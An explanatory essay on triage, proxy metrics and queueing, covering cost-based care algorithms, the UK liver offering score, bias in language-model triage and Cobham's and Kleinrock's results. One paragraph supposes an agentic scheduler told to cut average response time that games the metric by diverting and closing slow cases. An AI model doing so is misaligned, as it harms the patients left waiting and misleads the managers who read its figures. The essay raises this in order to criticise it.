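# Harms of omission when AI agents optimize operational triage on proxy metrics

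## Triage, scheduling and harm by omission

Triage is the sorting of cases by urgency when a service cannot deal with all of them at once. Emergency departments do it at the front desk, ambulance services do it over the telephone, and police control rooms do it with incoming calls. The scheduler is the person, rule or program that decides which waiting case comes next. For most of the history of triage, this was a surgeon or a nurse, but Basu (2026) observes in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that emergency departments, nurse lines and patient portals increasingly let software make the first estimate of urgency. Managers have to judge such software by something they can measure, often a proxy metric, which is a quantity that stands in for what they want. For example, they may measure average response time instead of patients' recovery. A scheduler can do well on the proxy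 while the cases it ranks low wait far too long and are harmed because help did not come in time.

### From the battlefield to the dispatch desk

The word "triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort. Turner and Shah (2024), in *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)*, credit the modern practice to Larrey, a French army surgeon who developed it around 1792. Armies then left their wounded on the field until the battle ended, which often delayed care by 24 to 36 hours. Larrey's horse-drawn ambulances cut the delay to about an hour at best. His field hospital surgeons treated the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank, and the less severely wounded waited, by design, until the surgeons had finished with the grave cases.

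According to *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, the original priority of triage was to preserve an army's manpower, and the health of the wounded came second. That fits a little awkwardly with the story of Larrey's humanity, but it shows that people choose what triage is for.

Emergency departments began using triage in the twentieth century, at first informally. In the 1990s, around 20 senior emergency doctors and nurses in Manchester, who thought the existing practice chaotic, wrote a common method. *Manchester Triage System* (Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad, 2026) describes how it works. The nurse picks one of 53 flowcharts based on the patient's complaint, checks a series of signs such as oxygen saturation or severity of pain, and assigns one of five colours. Each colour has a target maximum wait, from zero minutes for red to 240 for blue. Most American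 emergency departments use a different five-level scale, the Emergency Severity Index, which also takes into account how many tests and treatments the patient will probably need.

Dispatchers have a harder job because they cannot see the patient. IAED Journal's *BABY STEPS* traces the scripted approach to Salt Lake City, where the fire department's medical consultant, Dr Clawson, wrote 29 protocols in 1978, with key questions for dispatchers to ask callers. The department began using a working version a year later. Bohm and Kurland (2018) explain in *The accuracy of medical dispatch* that Nordic and other European services tend to rely more on the dispatcher's experience. The two reviewed 18 studies of how accurately dispatch systems sort calls, and rated the overall quality of the evidence low to very low.

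### The five parts of an automated system

A case passes through five parts of a triage system and can go wrong in any of them. Intake collects facts such as a caller's answers, a nurse's measurements or a patient's record. The score turns those facts into a category or a number. The queue rule uses the scores, and perhaps the time each case has waited, to decide who comes next. The exit is whatever takes a case off the list, which may be treatment, telephone advice, a referral, a patient giving up and going home, or a clerk closing the file. The last part is the performance figure, which managers read afterwards.

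INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026) gives the example of a 69-year-old man with a minor head cut from a collapsed ceiling. He is a little dizzy but is walking and checking on others, so he looks low-risk. He also takes warfarin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, and may be bleeding inside his skull. If intake misses the warfarin, no triage score can account for it.

The score and the queue rule are easy to confuse because many systems combine them. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) describes a common hospital arrangement in which an algorithm identifies the disease from an X-ray and the patient gets a priority rank based on that diagnosis. The researchers Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem compared this with an algorithm that assigns the rank directly, without a diagnosis, and found the direct version significantly more efficient. But the direct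 version makes a long wait harder to investigate, because it leaves only the rank, and investigators can't check separately whether the diagnosis was wrong or the rule placed that disease too low.

The recorded end of a wait can also be misleading. Until 2017, the clock on an English ambulance call stopped when the first vehicle arrived. NHS England (2017), the body that runs the country's health service, complained in a letter that this vehicle, often a motorbike, could not transport a quarter of the patients who needed hospital treatment. Their wait was recorded as over while they were still waiting for an ambulance.

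A fixed rule covers only the middle of this chain, sorting the list by the scores it receives. An agentic scheduler is an AI agent that can repeatedly re-score, reorder, defer, divert or close cases by itself, using tools such as access to patient records. This could be a real improvement, because an agent that keeps checking can detect that a patient has got worse two hours after arrival, while a rule applied once at the door cannot. But the agent also controls how cases leave the queue. If it is instructed to reduce the average response time, it can send help sooner, or it can divert and close the slow cases, which a rule that only sorts cannot do. The tool that INFORMS describes is not an agent in this sense, since it suggests an urgency level and leaves the decision to a clinician.

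### Late compared with what?

Harm of omission is harm that a case suffers because a service it was due came too late or not at all. *Emergency department triage* (Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier, 2011) lists both delay and failure to give necessary care among the possible consequences of routine triage. Whether a service is late depends on what it is compared with, and there are two reasonable comparisons.

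One baseline is arrival order, in which patients are seen first come, first served. Suppose a woman with stomach pain arrives at 14:00 with three people ahead of her, and the only doctor spends 20 minutes on each patient. In arrival order, she sees the doctor at 15:00. Under triage, six patients with more urgent conditions arrive after her but go ahead of her, so she sees the doctor at 17:00, two hours later. If her appendix bursts in those two hours, triage has left her worse off than arrival order would have.

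The other baseline is what the case was owed by rule or promise. If the nurse had put this woman in the lowest Manchester category, with its limit of 240 minutes, the hospital would have kept its promise to her with an hour to spare. English ambulance services make promises of the same kind. London Ambulance Service's *Ambulance response categories* sets out four:

- Category 1, life-threatening illness or injury: seven minutes on average
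- Category 2, emergencies such as stroke: 18 minutes on average
- Category 3, urgent calls such as abdominal pain: within 120 minutes at least nine times out of ten
- Category 4, less urgent calls such as back pain: within 180 minutes at least nine times out of ten

Neither baseline is enough alone. Nearly everyone in the lower-priority classes waits longer than they would under arrival order, because the time that urgent patients gain has to come from somebody. The comparison is useful for measuring that delay, but a longer wait is weak evidence that anyone did wrong. Arrival order is also unsafe, since it leaves unstable patients in line behind stable ones.

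Promises have the opposite weakness because the people who make them can change them. South East Coast Ambulance Service's *Response time targets* notes that NHS England has currently relaxed the Category 2 average from 18 minutes to 30, although strokes are as urgent as before. A nine-in-ten standard can also be met even if the tenth caller waits all night.

Using both baselines separates two possible causes of a long wait. In a service so short of staff that everybody waits eight hours, the shortage can push a patient past the 180-minute limit even though the sorting added no delay. If a patient would have waited one hour in arrival order and instead waits eight, the queue rule added seven hours. Performance figures by category give only a hint of which cause is at work. Parallel Parliament's *Ambulance Services* reproduces the official figures for England in January 2026, which put the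 Category 1 average at just over eight minutes, about a minute above its standard. The shortfall was largest in Category 4, the lowest priority, where one call in ten waited longer than six hours and 37 minutes, more than double the three-hour limit. These figures are not enough to determine how much of the shortfall came from the order of service and how much from a lack of ambulances.

### Neglect and justified waiting

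A case is neglected when it waits without limit, or past its own limit, because others always go first. Queueing theorists call this starvation. A long wait is not neglect in itself, since triage can require one. It is justified when the people ahead actually needed help more and the delay stays within a limit that somebody could defend to the person waiting. Basu similarly holds that any system with finite capacity must sort, and that sorting is legitimate only to the extent that it tracks need.

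Whether a wait counts as too long depends on the time limit, which varies by triage system. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* lists limits for the least urgent of five levels of two hours on the Canadian scale, four on the Manchester scale and 24 on the Emergency Severity Index. A patient at that level who has waited five hours is past the limit in the first two systems but has 19 hours left in the third.

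### Why nobody notices

When no ambulance is sent, the only record is a call still on the list, whereas one sent to the wrong house can be traced through a log entry, a crew and a time. Basu has the same worry about software, where a low estimate can leave someone waiting "unseen in an inbox". Even good research can miss these people. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments, excluding patients who left before a clinician saw them. The exclusion is understandable, because the study judged how urgent a case had been from the care the patient went on to receive. But anyone studying omissions would look among the people who gave up waiting.

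The harm is also spread across many people. If a change to the queue rule makes forty patients each wait half an hour longer, no one would investigate any of the delays, even if one of the patients was bleeding internally.

No single person causes the delay. The NHS England letter reported that, under the old English targets, services often sent several vehicles to the same patient in a race to stop the clock. In NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017), its medical director for acute care, Keith Willett, blamed this system for "hidden waits" elsewhere. If a caller across town waited an extra hour as a result, nobody involved had decided that this caller should wait. The dispatcher was following the target, the officials who wrote the target wanted fast responses, and the crews went where the dispatcher sent them. If a program replaces the dispatcher, the people involved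 also include its designers and whoever chose the metric.

### Low-visibility cases

Omissions are most likely in low-visibility cases, where the data or metrics that the scheduler uses reflect the need poorly.

Some stroke patients have atypical symptoms, and the complaint recorded for them may not suggest a stroke. Bohm and Kurland cite a study of confirmed strokes in Salt Lake City in which dispatchers had recorded more than one in ten under the complaint "sick person" and about another one in ten as a fall.

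Other patients have thin records. The hospitals that Sax and colleagues examined belong to Kaiser Permanente, which also runs a health plan, and patients outside the plan mostly lacked the score that sums up a member's existing illnesses. After adjustment for other differences, their risk of getting too low an urgency level was 15% higher than members', and their risk of getting too high a level was 10% higher. Staff who know less about a patient would be expected to make errors in both directions, but the study did not test whether the missing history was the cause.

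Some needs are not counted by any metric. Before 2017, English ambulance services labelled calls Red or Green, and Green calls had no mandated response time. According to NHS Providers' *New ambulance standards will save more lives*, Green calls made up half of all calls, about five million a year. A board paper from NHS England (2017) described increasingly long waits for some of them, often for elderly and frail patients. Services reported these figures locally, and the public could not see them. The 2017 reform gave these calls a target. The waits of more than six hours in January 2026 are bad, but such waits now have to be published.

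### Four terms for error

The rest of the subject requires a few terms for scoring mistakes. For example, a score might sort 100 cases, ten of them truly urgent, into two groups.

| | Ranked urgent | Ranked not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Not urgent | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The three urgent cases that the score ranked low are false negatives, and the 15 ordinary cases that it ranked high are false positives. Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that the score ranks high, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Under-triage means giving a case a lower urgency than its condition warrants. When cases are sorted into only two groups, under-triage is the same as a false negative. On a five-level scale, it also includes smaller errors, such as assigning level III to a patient who should have been assigned level II.

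The score in the table is right about 82 cases. A score that ranked everybody as not urgent would be right about 90 and would miss all ten emergencies, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when urgent cases are rare. It also matters what one divides by. The three missed cases are 3% of all patients and 30% of the urgent ones. Sax and colleagues' results show the same gap on a large scale: nurses under-triaged 3.3% of all visits, which sounds negligible, yet the sensitivity for patients with high-acuity needs was only 65.9%. (The two figures use somewhat different definitions, and they concern a version of the index that has since had a successor.)

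INFORMS argues that a false negative is worse than a false positive, because it can be fatal, while a false positive may only mean extra tests. That seems right for a single patient. In a queue, false positives also take up places, and Zaloznik Djordjevic and colleagues warn that too many can lengthen the wait for truly urgent patients. In the table, the three missed patients are behind 22 people, 15 of whom could have waited.

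## How the ranking score stands in for need

In a real waiting room, nobody knows for certain which ten of a hundred patients are urgent, and hospital records have no field for need. The people who build a score therefore fit a model to predict a proxy that the records do contain. If the proxy understates some patients' need more than others', those patients will wait behind people who need help less, even if the model predicts the proxy accurately.

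### Building a score

The designers first choose the target, the quantity the score will predict. An emergency department could choose the urgency level the triage nurse assigned, admission to a ward, death within 30 days, or the cost of the patient's care. All of these are flawed. Admission depends partly on whether a bed was free. Death within 30 days misses the people fast treatment saved. A man whose doctors unblocked his coronary artery in time counts as a survivor, just like a man who came in with a cold.

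The designers next choose the features, which are facts about a patient that will be available when the program calculates the score, such as age, pulse and past diagnoses. They then fit a model to past cases, adjusting it until its predictions are as close as possible to the recorded targets. When a new patient arrives, the model predicts the target from the patient's features, and the program ranks all the patients by their predicted targets.

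In symbols, let N be a patient's need, Y the proxy that the designers chose as the target, and X the features. If the fitting goes well, the score is

S = E[Y | X],

the average value of the proxy among patients with those features. Need does not appear in it. If N and Y are on the same scale, the error for a group g at a score s is

gap(g, s) = E[N − Y | S = s, group g].

A positive gap means the group's need exceeds its proxy at that score. If everybody had the same gap, the ranking would still be right on average, because adding the same amount to every score changes nobody's place. A group is ranked too low when its gap is larger than that of the patients it competes with.

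Suppose a care programme has two places and ranks four candidates by cost. Anna and Ben live near a good hospital and get all the care they need, while Carla and Dev live far away and get only 60% of what they need.

| Patient | Cost of care needed | Share received | Actual cost (the score) | Rank by score | Rank by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $10,000 | 100% | $10,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | $8,000 | 100% | $8,000 | 2 | 4 |
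| Carla | $12,000 | 60% | $7,200 | 3 | 1 |
| Dev | $9,000 | 60% | $5,400 | 4 | 3 |

The programme takes Anna and Ben, even though Carla needs the most care and Ben needs the least. Someone with Carla's score who lives near the hospital would need $7,200 of care. Carla needs $12,000, so her gap is $4,800.

The score in this example predicts cost perfectly, so an engineer who compared its predictions with actual costs would find nothing wrong. More data would not help, because it would still be about cost. Hiding the patients' addresses from the model might not help much, because their past spending is low for the same reason. This kind of error is called label bias, because the fault lies in the target (the "label") that the model learns from.

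It is also related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four kinds:

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus some error, so choosing the cases with the highest measure also favours cases whose error happens to flatter them.
- Extremal: the measure and the goal go together in ordinary cases but come apart in unusual ones.
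- Causal: the two are correlated, but changing the measure does not change the goal.
- Adversarial: people who know about the measure manipulate it for their own ends.

Ranking the four patients by cost is closest to the regressional form of Goodhart's law, except that the error favours Anna and Ben every time instead of being random.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known real case closely resembles this example. Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one that predicted each patient's health care costs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had less access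 to care, so the health system spent less on them, and the algorithm gave them lower scores than their illness warranted.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, while those from the 55th to the 96th percentile could get in depending on their doctor's input. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The omission was hard to notice because patients who fell below the cut-off would probably never have known that the programme existed.

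The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own check of more than 3.5 million patients nationwide. Together they settled on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, which is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the problem. The new target probably still understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because it counts only diagnosed conditions and these people have more undiagnosed ones.

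The mistake was to treat a ranking by cost as a ranking of medical need. Cost would have been a sensible target if the only goal had been to save money, since the most expensive patients offer the largest potential savings. The designers don't seem to have meant any harm, and the researchers stressed that reasonable choices can produce this kind of bias.

### The UK's liver offering scheme

The UK's score for allocating donor livers is harder to judge, because it did much of what its designers wanted. Until 2018, the UK offered these scarce organs to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with a national ranking of patients for livers from donors who had died of brain injuries, about half of the supply. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to a nearby centre, where doctors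 choose the recipient.

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the health service considered three goals for the scheme. Giving livers to the sickest patients would keep deaths on the waiting list low. Giving them to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant would get the most use out of each liver. The health service chose the third goal, benefit, which is the extra life a patient gains from the transplant. The charity says the three goals "would each pick a different person", so no score could have satisfied all of them.

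The scheme measures benefit with the Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind it, which they fitted to national registry data. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The score combines the two predictions and also depends on the donor, so the ranking changes with each liver. The patient with the highest score for a liver gets the first offer.

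The predictions look only five years ahead. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, attributes this to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, and says it underestimates the benefit to younger people. If T₁ is a patient's survival in years with the transplant and T₀ is survival without it, the score is roughly

E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)],

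where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose a man of 65 would live one year without a transplant and 12 with one, and a woman of 30 would live three years without and 35 with. Over their whole lives, he would gain 11 years and she would gain 32. Within five years, he gains four and she gains two, so he gets the liver.

That might still be the right decision for this one liver, because he would die first without it and she could have the next one. But in most cases, the time a patient has already waited doesn't count. The British Liver Trust says this is because research found that waiting time did not help achieve any of the three goals. So if another patient like him joins the list before each new liver arrives, the woman can be passed over every time until she becomes much sicker.

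Life gained within five years is a decent measure for someone who has only a few years left either way, but a poor one for a 30-year-old with decades to gain. This mismatch is closest to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law.

The critics found signs that something like this was happening. The charities' statement quotes a modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that older patients, even those not sick enough to meet the minimum criteria for the list, had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with very severe disease. The statement also describes a patient who waited more than three years, could not work by the second year, and received a liver at 39. A score based on survival does not count those lost years as harm, because the patient lived.

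Liver cancer is hard for any such score to handle, because a tumour can grow past the point of treatment while blood tests of liver function still look good. In 2023, Attia and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* about what its title called "implausible algorithm output" and argued for more transparency. The scheme's overseers adjusted the algorithm to address an unintended consequence for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer. In April 2025, PSC Support and the other charities were still asking whether the change had worked.

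Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplants did not get worse. Mortality also evened out across the age range as more livers went to older patients. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the UK introduced national sharing at the same time as the new score, so it is hard to tell how much the score contributed.

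Later results are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* followed patients who joined the list up to September 2024. After the change, the share who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining ranged from 6% to 12% by year, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, but the early fall in deaths clearly did not hold in every year.

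According to the same review, the scheme's managers updated the score's estimates in October 2022 and in May 2023 set the factor for being in hospital to zero. That factor had been statistically significant in the models for patients without cancer. A hospital can change it by admitting a patient, so it is clearly open to the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, though that may not be why the managers dropped it.

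A full review of the scheme followed in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, which responds to a draft from that September, says the main recommendations were to move the score towards need, take account of quality of life and more clinical factors, and stop using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would also have a way to appeal, and some diagnoses would earn extra points. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the critics' papers, would lead the implementation with Lisa Mumford.

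A needs-based score would be a new proxy, and it would underrate some patients too. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. These patients can be very unwell for years without being close to death, so a score that measured need only by the risk of dying could rank them low again. The charity therefore wants the score to include quality of life from the start. It also wants the centres to keep control of the other half of the livers until the new system has proved fair, because doctors there have helped some patients whom the national score ranked low. The charity's caution is understandable because, by its account, changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

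### Learning from the triage nurse

Emergency departments have a more convenient target than cost or survival, since a nurse assigns an urgency level at nearly every visit. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) notes that researchers usually test language models for triage by comparing their output with the levels that nurses or doctors assigned. The nurse's level is a reasonable target because the nurse saw the patient, but in the Californian hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, nurses missed about a third of the patients with high-acuity needs. A model that copied those nurses exactly would miss the same patients and still get a perfect score when tested against the nurses' levels.

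Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, reports from the same research that the relative risk of nurses under-triaging a patient was 18.5% greater for Black patients than for white patients, and the relative risk of assigning too high a level was 4.6% greater. If nurses under-triaged 30 of every 1,000 white patients, they would under-triage about 36 of every 1,000 Black patients. The difference is small for any one patient, but a model trained on millions of visits could learn it and apply it wherever the model is used.

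Such differences do not all prove bias. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) cautions that unequal access to health care makes such comparisons hard to interpret. If some patients have no family doctor and come to the emergency department with milder problems, nurses would be right to give them less urgent levels on average, even when they report the same complaint as other patients. That project used videos of simulated patients to avoid this problem. Sax and colleagues partly addressed it by judging each level against the care the patient went on to need.

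*Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that a model can pick up a bias of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned four existing language models, training them further on real emergency department data, and then changed only the references to a patient's sex in the triage notes. The models rated women's conditions as less severe than identical conditions in men. The difference was larger when the nurse was a woman or the patient reported more pain, and smaller when the nurse had more experience.

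The researchers attribute this difference to bias in the nurses' judgement, which the models learned and so made visible. That is plausible, since the size of the difference depended on who had done the triage, although some bias may also have come from the models' original training. Either way, a hospital that used such a model would rank women in its waiting room too low.

This is again the regressional form of Goodhart's law, with an error biased in one direction. Fitting a model more closely to the nurses' levels makes the problem worse in one respect, because the model reproduces their mistakes more faithfully.

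### Changing one detail in the record

Guerra-Adames and colleagues change one detail and check whether the model's rating changes. This method also works on models not trained on nurses' decisions. Its weakness is that a changed rating shows only that the detail affected the model, not which rating was right.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* that avoids this problem by using what later happened to the patients. The researchers used emergency department records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open-source language models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and which should go first. With neutral records, all three models picked out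 the higher-risk patients well above chance. The researchers then added details such as a history of psychiatric emergencies or frequent visits, and checked whether the models changed their choice.

Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports on 221,556 comparisons. In up to 9.4% of them, describing patients as frequent visitors turned the choice away from the one who later deteriorated. Mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor description caused some harm of this kind in every model and dataset. If its worst rate carried over to a full waiting room, a frequent visitor competing with 20 similar patients would lose about two places. That could be harmless when the department is quiet but dangerous when each place adds half an hour to the wait.

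Stigmatising phrases did more damage than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Part of this effect may come from the content of the phrases, because some differed in medical facts as well as tone. One pair contrasted a patient on maintenance therapy for opioid use disorder with a patient who had injected heroin that day. Lowering the priority of patients who went on to deteriorate was still an error.

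Adding a patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift, which is encouraging. However, UCSF's *Editor's Pick* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues that did find an effect. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only personal details such as race, income or housing. According to *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, the models tended to rate marginalised groups as too urgent. That protects those patients but moves others back in a queue. The two studies used different models and measures, and Jarrett's main advice is for hospitals to test each model separately, against real outcomes, before they use it.

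A triage model could favour white patients without any mention of race if it relies on details that correlate with race. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) added 32 kinds of detail to 220 patient records, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and asked gpt-4o-mini for an urgency level. For about three quarters of the details, the two versions led to significantly different levels. Some details moved the level in the same direction in both versions. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, and white patients in the hospital's data were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to arrive by ambulance. The study is small and tested one older model, and some of the details, such as a recent discharge from hospital, could reasonably affect a nurse's decision too.

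*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models handled missing data and patients unlike those in the training data better than conventional machine learning did, which is an advantage for patients with sparse records. But *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* tested models at five points in the conversation between nurse and patient, and found that information given after the opening complaint did not improve their triage. For a stroke patient whose recorded complaint is a fall, the later answers may be the only sign of the stroke.

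The added details show the causal kind of Goodhart's law. Frequent visits may correlate with less urgent problems on average, but writing "17 visits in the past 12 months" in a record changes the patient's rank without changing their need. If nurses learned which phrases moved patients down the list, the adversarial kind could follow, as it did when English ambulance services raced to stop the clock. A nurse worried about a patient might leave out a psychiatric history to protect the patient's place, and the doctor who eventually saw the patient would then lack important information.

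## How priority rules move waiting onto the lowest-ranked cases

Even if a score measured need perfectly, someone would still rank last. How long that person waits depends on the queue rule and on how busy the service is. The simplest rule is static priority, where a higher class always goes first, however long a lower one has waited. In the 1950s and 1960s, queueing theorists worked out how this rule affects average waits, and their results help explain how a service can serve its urgent cases well while the rest wait for hours.

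### How long each class waits

A hypothetical walk-in clinic has one doctor. Consultations average ten minutes, so she could see six patients an hour if she were never idle. An average of 5.4 patients arrive each hour, so the load (arriving work divided by capacity) is 0.9. The doctor is free a tenth of the time, but patients still queue because they arrive at random, sometimes several together, and some consultations run far over ten minutes. The figures below assume that consultation lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short consultations and a few very long ones. If she sees patients in order of arrival, they wait 90 minutes on average.

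Suppose a nurse puts a third of the patients in an urgent class, which always goes ahead of the routine class. The urgent patients contribute a load of 0.3 and the routine patients 0.6. The doctor finishes with each patient before calling the next.

Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, worked out the average wait for each class in a queue like this. The paper's example is messages waiting for a crowded communication channel.

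An urgent patient waits for the current consultation to end and for any urgent patients already in line. The first part takes nine minutes on average, because the doctor is busy 90% of the time and a consultation in progress has, on average, another ten minutes to run. (It may seem that it should be five, but a new arrival is more likely to walk in during a long consultation than a short one.) For the second part, call the average urgent wait W₁. The urgent patients in line bring 0.3 minutes of work for every minute of that wait, so they add 0.3 × W₁. Therefore

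W₁ = 9 + 0.3 W₁,

which gives W₁ = 9 / 0.7, or 12.9 minutes.

A routine patient has to wait for more people. If W₂ is the average routine wait, it consists of:

- nine minutes for the current consultation
- 3.9 minutes for urgent patients already in line (0.3 × 12.9)
- 0.6 × W₂ for routine patients already in line
- 0.3 × W₂ for urgent patients who arrive later and go ahead

Solving for W₂ gives 128.6 minutes. The doctor spends almost 39 of those minutes on people who arrived after the routine patient.

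For any number of classes, with class 1 the most urgent, Cobham's formula is

Wₖ = W₀ / [(1 − σₖ₋₁)(1 − σₖ)].

Here W₀ is the average time left on the case in service (nine minutes in the clinic), and σₖ is the combined load of class k and every class above it. For the top class, σₖ₋₁ is zero. For the bottom class, 1 − σₖ is the spare capacity of the whole service. This is only 0.1 in the clinic, and dividing by such a small number makes the wait long. Patients in the top class are largely protected from this because a routine patient can delay them only by already being with the doctor when they arrive.

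### The conservation law

Under static priority, the average wait across all patients is still 90 minutes. Each urgent patient waits 77 minutes less than they would in arrival order, and each routine patient waits 39 minutes longer. There are twice as many routine patients, so the differences cancel out.

Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that this has to happen. If ρ is the load of each class and W its average wait, then the sum

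ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + …

is the same under every queue rule that the proof covers. In the clinic, it is 81 minutes, whether one calculates 0.9 × 90 for arrival order or 0.3 × 12.9 + 0.6 × 128.6 for static priority.

Those 81 minutes are the average amount of work in the waiting room. Patients add work when they arrive, and the doctor gets through it at her own pace. Neither the arrivals nor her pace depends on whom she calls next, so the priority rule can change who is waiting but not how much work they represent. This also holds for rules that raise a patient's priority as they wait, which divide the same 81 minutes differently among patients.

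*On Kleinrock's Theorem* lists three conditions for the theorem. No server is idle while a case is waiting, the order of service does not affect when cases arrive or how long they take, and no case is interrupted once service begins. Kleinrock also assumed that arrivals are random, and Schrage (1970), in *An Alternative Proof of a Conservation Law for the Queue G/G/1*, later relaxed the conditions. The mathematics is harder with several servers, and Federgruen and Groenevelt (1988), in *M/G/c Queueing Systems with Multiple Customer Classes*, studied which combinations of average waits are possible in such systems.

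In medicine, the second condition is the most likely to fail. A patient with an infected cut might need ten minutes of care today, but a hospital bed if left until next week. If delay makes cases take longer to treat, seeing those patients early reduces the total work. Waiting also falls when patients give up and go home untreated, but that is not a good way to reduce it.

The law weights each wait by the work involved. Suppose two patients are waiting for a doctor, and one needs 60 minutes while the other needs ten. If she sees the long case first, the waits are zero and 60 minutes, an average of 30. If she sees the short case first, the waits are zero and ten, an average of five. The weighted sum is 600 both times (10 × 60 or 60 × 10), but the plain average is one-sixth as long in the second order. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness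 of triage algorithms*, mention that an algorithm could pick out quick jobs and put them first to reduce the average wait. In a clinic judged on its average wait, this means that patients with complicated problems go last.

Triage can still be worthwhile, because the law applies to minutes of waiting, and a minute's wait harms a patient with a heart attack far more than one with a sprained ankle. If the nurse has sorted people correctly, moving 77 minutes of waiting from each urgent patient to two routine ones could save lives. But the extra waiting also falls on any urgent patient whom the nurse put in the routine class by mistake.

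### When the clinic gets busier

The table shows what happens to the average waits, in minutes, when the clinic gets busier or the nurse upgrades more patients.

| Total load | Load of the urgent class | Urgent wait | Routine wait | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | no classes | – | – | 90 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 12.9 | 128.6 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 13.6 | 271 | 190 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 22.5 | 225 | 90 |
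| 1.05 | 0.30 | 14.3 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

If the clinic is open day and night, just seven more routine patients a day, on top of about 130, raise the load from 0.90 to 0.95. The routine wait more than doubles, to four and a half hours, but the urgent wait rises by 43 seconds, so a manager who looked only at the urgent class would see almost no change.

At a load of 1.05, more work arrives than the doctor can do. Urgent patients still wait about 14 minutes, however long this continues, but the routine queue grows by about seven people a day. This is neglect in the strict sense, since there is no limit to how long a routine patient can wait. In a real clinic, people would start to leave, and the queue would settle at the length they were willing to tolerate.

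The waits in the 0.60 row have a different cause. The number of patients is the same as at the start, but the nurse now puts two thirds of them in the urgent class instead of one third. She may have become more cautious, or patients may have learned what to say. The wait for those she upgrades falls from 129 minutes to 22.5. Those who were urgent all along now wait almost ten minutes longer. The remaining third, still classed as routine, wait 225 minutes, and the doctor spends 135 of those on urgent patients who arrived after them. This is priority inflation, in which so many cases move up that the upper class becomes congested. Each upgrade can look reasonable to the nurse because the longer waits fall on other patients.

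These are long-run averages for one doctor and a steady flow of patients. A real emergency department has several doctors, quiet nights and busy Monday afternoons, so its waits are unlikely to match these exactly. With more doctors, waits at a given load are shorter, but the lowest class's wait still grows the most as spare capacity runs out.

### Brain scans that no device looks for

Radiology departments already use software that reorders cases in this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 devices that check scans for signs of disease and move suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. Most of them look for a single condition. Thompson and colleagues at the FDA modelled one such device and found that it helps most when a department is busy and short-staffed. Cobham's formula implies that the device also delays other patients most under these conditions.

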